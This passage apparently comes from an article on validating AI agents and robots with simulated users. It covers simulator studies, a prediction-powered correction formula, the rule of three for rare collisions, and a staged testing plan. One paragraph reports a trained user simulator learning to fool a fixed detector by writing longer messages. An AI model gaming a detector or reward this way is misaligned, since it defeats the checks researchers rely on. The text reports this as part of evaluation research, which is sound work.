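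More elaborate personas can have the same problem. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several methods with 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. Two existing ways of adding personas made the conversations harder to tell from human ones but widened the gap to more than 30 points.

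Kantharuban and Mueller's own method condenses a recorded conversation into a list of numbers, then turns them into written instructions for the simulator. It reduced the gap to 12 points with Gemini and made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini. It widened the gap from 21 points to more than 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. They recommend measuring agreement on outcomes directly, since a more humanlike persona doesn't guarantee it. They did not test whether their simulators rank several agents correctly.

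Researchers can also train a model on real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used such a model, UserLM, in *Flipping the Dialogue* to simulate coding and maths conversations, and GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They took this as confirmation that assistants struggle with more realistic users. But a simulator can also lower the score by failing to explain the task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) shows a conversation in which UserLM-8B stops before giving all the requirements.

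Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the task and for fooling a detector of simulated users. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. To count as valid, a conversation had to end properly, cover at least 80% of the task, pass some basic quality checks and be classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The final simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one. Most still failed, and the measure doesn't show whether an assistant would succeed as often with people as with the simulator.

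*MIMESIS* reports that its simulator, also trained on human conversations, came very close to matching the outcomes with people on τ-bench. Its calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 as the customer and 8.1 between groups of people. However, its communication style scored only 52 out of 100, compared with 87 for people. The paper also names GPT-5.5 as the agent, but its figure for success with people, 63.6%, is what Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the simulated and human customers talked to different agents, the calibration error reflects the change of agent as well as the change of customer.

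For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a simulated user on the conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows, as a correlation, how well three methods predicted which questions people would get right.

| Method | People helped by GPT-4o | People helped by Llama |
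|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot directly, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user was a worse guide than no user at all, mainly because it did not reproduce people's mistakes. Training on human conversations improved it a lot, but with Llama it was still only slightly better than asking the chatbot directly. Any new simulator should therefore have to beat that simple alternative.

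### Correcting a simulated result with a human sample

Even a mediocre simulator can make a human trial more precise if researchers measure its errors. They run the simulator on a large set of tasks and have people attempt n of those tasks, picked at random. They then calculate:

estimate = λ · (average simulated result on all tasks) + average of (human result − λ · simulated result) on the n tasks

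The weight λ sets how much the simulation counts. If it is 0, the estimate is simply the average human result.

Suppose people attempt 200 tasks and the agent succeeds on 60% of them. With simulated users it succeeds on 80% of the same 200 tasks but 76% of the full set of 10,000, so the 200 tasks were apparently a little easier than average. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 76 + (60 − 0.5 × 80), or 58%, which is the human result lowered by half of the 4-point difference between the two simulated results.

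If the simulator overstates every success rate by the same amount, the error cancels out. Lowering every simulated rate by 10 points would leave the estimate at 58%, because the simulated results are added once and subtracted once. This is a version of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) cites their paper.

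The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and the simulated result on the same task. If there are so many simulated runs that their average has practically no random error, the variance of the estimate is

(σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₛ + λ²σₛ²) / n

where σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and the simulated results. This is smallest when λ = ρσₕ/σₛ, and it then equals (1 − ρ²) times the variance of a trial with people alone.

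| Correlation ρ | Reduction in variance | 200 human conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 238 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 312 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 556 |

In *SimulatorArena*, the ordinary correlation for single conversations was about 0.40 on both tasks, so the simulation would save about 16%. The 0.77 for tutoring can't be used in the formula because it is a rank correlation between group averages. The formula would give a saving of about 40% for Chang and colleagues' correlations of 0.63 and 0.65, but these also compare averages, taken over several people answering the same question.

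The best λ is also the slope of the line that predicts human results from simulated ones. Bean and colleagues estimated this slope for simulated patients and found it indistinguishable from zero for naming relevant conditions. The formula would therefore give those patients almost no weight, and a trial would need about as many people as it would without them. Trusting them fully, by setting λ to 1, would be worse than ignoring them, because it doubles the variance if ρ is 0 and the simulated results vary as much as the human ones.

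Even a perfect simulator may not reach a high ρ, because people given the same task get different results. Suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the simulator predicts each rate exactly. Luck still partly decides whether a single human conversation succeeds, so ρ is only about 0.58 and the variance falls by a third. In *SimulatorArena*, 34 pairs of people worked on the same maths problem with the same chatbot, and in 35% of the pairs only one person found the right answer.

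The correction also applies only to the people and the agent in the trial. A sample of young Americans can't correct a result for older Kenyans, and researchers need new human conversations after a major change to the agent.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

The correction helps little with rare failures. If nobody in the human sample has a collision, researchers cannot tell whether the simulator predicts collisions correctly. They can only put an upper limit on the true collision rate.

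If the collision rate per encounter is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision, or about 4,700 with one collision.

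In the mall trial by Shiomi and colleagues, a robot had about 80 encounters an hour. At that rate, 3,000 encounters would take around 37 hours, which is feasible. But showing that serious injuries happen in fewer than one in a million encounters would take a single robot more than four years of continuous driving.

A robot also has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. One with a true collision rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a collision. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

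The encounters must be independent and typical of those the robot will have in use. Meeting the same 300 office workers ten times each provides less evidence than meeting 3,000 different people, and a month on a wide, dry pavement shows little about a narrow one in the rain. If developers change how the robot moves, the old encounters may no longer count as evidence.

Splitting the collision rate into two parts can reduce the number of encounters a trial needs. If the robot causes conflicts in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, and people fail to escape fewer than 1 in 10 conflicts, the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000. About 370 encounters without a conflict and 36 staged conflicts without a collision would show both with 95% confidence. However, the staged conflicts would have to be as hard to escape as real ones, which is difficult to arrange safely. The calculation also leaves out people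 who would have been safe if the robot had not startled them.

### A staged test

Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to compare agents broadly in simulation and then have people complete a smaller set of tasks. The same approach could work for robots and vehicles, with a limited deployment as a third stage.

In the first stage, developers test each system with several kinds of simulated people. For a delivery robot, these could include pedestrians replayed from recordings, cooperative ones, ones who react late and ones who never notice the robot. The developers fix the failures they find and drop any system that does badly with every kind. They keep at least one kind out of training and tuning, so that the system can't learn to exploit it. Even if the systems rank in the same order with every kind, the simulations may share an error.

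The second stage is a trial with people that includes both easy and hard cases. It should also include cases where the simulated people disagreed, because those results depend most on how real people react. Hard cases are rarer in practice than in the trial, so developers have to weight the results by how common each kind of case is. Suppose people attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks with an agent, which fails 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The raw failure rate is 11%, but if only a fifth of real tasks are hard, the expected rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6%.

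Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same when real people replace the simulated ones. They also advise using different human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. Developers can't use real people to test how chatbots respond to suicidal users, so they have less evidence when they release such a chatbot and more reason to start with a small release.

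The third stage is a limited deployment, for example with a few slow robots on a few streets. The developers decide in advance what would make them stop, such as one collision with a person or more than two emergency stops per 100 encounters. Emergency stops and near misses are much more common than collisions, so they can reveal a problem sooner. For a chatbot, experts can review a random sample of conversations, since users don't notice every mistake. By the rule of three, 300 conversations without a harmful answer would show that the rate is probably below 1%, provided the experts recognise every harmful answer.

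Passers-by on those streets have not volunteered for a test, which is a good reason to remove as many failures as possible in the earlier stages. The deployment also produces recordings of people reacting to the robot, which the designers of the standard pedestrian models did not have. Developers can use some of these recordings to improve the simulated pedestrians and keep the rest to check the improved simulation before testing the next version of the robot.
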